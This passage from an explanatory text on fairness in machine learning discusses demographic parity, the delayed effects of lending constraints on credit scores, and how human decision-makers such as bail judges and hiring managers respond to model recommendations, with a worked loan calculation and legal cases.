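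Lowering the higher rate can also be the right aim. If a tax authority audits one group twice as often as another with the same rate of fraud, few people would want it to equalize the rates by auditing the second group more. Whether levelling down does harm depends on whether a positive decision helps or burdens the person.

### Whom the model selects, and what happens to them

Equal positive rates also do not determine which members of a group the model selects. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2012) warned in *Fairness Through Awareness* that an organisation could meet demographic parity by deliberately choosing unsuitable people from one group. Those people's later failures would seem to justify excluding the group.

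An employer can select the same share of each group and still choose poorly from one of them, without bad intent. Suppose it selects 20% of each group, but its score ranks majority applicants well and minority applicants no better than chance, perhaps because the training data contained few minority applicants. If 90% of the selected majority applicants do well in the job and 50% of the selected minority applicants do, the next model will learn from records that make the minority look weak. Equal opportunity only partly solves this, because employers mostly learn who was suitable among the people they hired.

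Selection can harm people even when the model's probabilities are accurate. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied what happens to borrowers' credit scores after a loan. In their simulation, repaying raises a score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. For a borrower who repays with probability $\rho$, the expected change is

$$75\rho-150(1-\rho)=225\rho-150,$$

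which is positive only if $\rho$ is above two-thirds. The table applies this to group $B$ in the earlier lending example, where 100 people have an 80% chance of repaying, 200 have a 60% chance, 300 have a 40% chance and 400 have a 20% chance.

| Threshold for group B | Approved | Average change in score across the group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100 | +3 |
| 0.5 | 300 | 0 |
| 0.4 (equal opportunity by levelling up) | 600 | −18 |

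The rule that gives group $B$ the most loans also lowers its scores the most. A critic of levelling down would prefer this rule, but a critic who looks at later credit scores would reject it. If a default costs a lender four times what a repaid loan earns, the lender breaks even when the chance of repayment is 80%. Lending to people whose chance of repayment is between two-thirds and 80% would then help them at the lender's expense. A constraint can therefore help a group, harm it or leave it unaffected, depending on how many people's loan decisions it changes and how likely those people are to repay.

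This model measures harm by changes in credit score, which leaves out the benefits of what the loan pays for, such as a car that lets someone keep a job. People who never get a loan also miss the chance to build a credit record. *Fairness Is Not Static* (D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020) simulated lending over many rounds and found that conclusions from a single step need not hold in the long run. Still, before imposing a constraint, a lender can estimate default rates among the extra borrowers it would approve, and the calculation above shows which of them a default would hurt most.

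### From the model's output to the final decision

Most of these constraints apply to a model's output, but in hiring, lending and bail a person often makes the final decision. Suppose a model recommends 50% of applicants in each of two groups. If managers accept 90% of the recommendations for one group and 70% for the other, the final rates are 45% and 35%. The second is 78% of the first, so the process fails the four-fifths comparison even though the model's rates are equal.

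In Kentucky, for example, a 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail and made release without a cash payment the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, found that racial disparities in bail grew after the law took effect, partly because judges in counties with more white residents followed the new default more often. The same judges were also more likely to override it for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar moderate risk.

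Evidence from 2025 is mixed on how much people defer to a model. In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed a randomised trial in which a judge received risk scores in only some cases. The recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's cash bail decisions. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen job applications with simulated AI recommendations. People working alone, or with unbiased recommendations, chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, people followed them up to 90% of the time.

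The second result gives a reason to constrain the model even when a person makes the final decision. But it comes from an online experiment in which mistakes had little consequence for the participants, while a judge is accountable for real decisions and often has information that the model lacks. An organisation can check how its own staff respond to the model by recording each recommendation with the final decision and comparing override rates by group.

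Equal final rates may not protect an employer either. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), candidates for promotion in a state agency first had to pass a written test. About 54% of Black candidates passed, compared with 80% of white candidates, a ratio of 68%. The state then promoted 23% of all the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones, and argued that these final rates defeated the discrimination claim. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the Black candidates who failed the test had lost their chance at promotion. An employer that uses a model to shortlist applicants therefore has to check selection rates at the shortlist and at the final decision.
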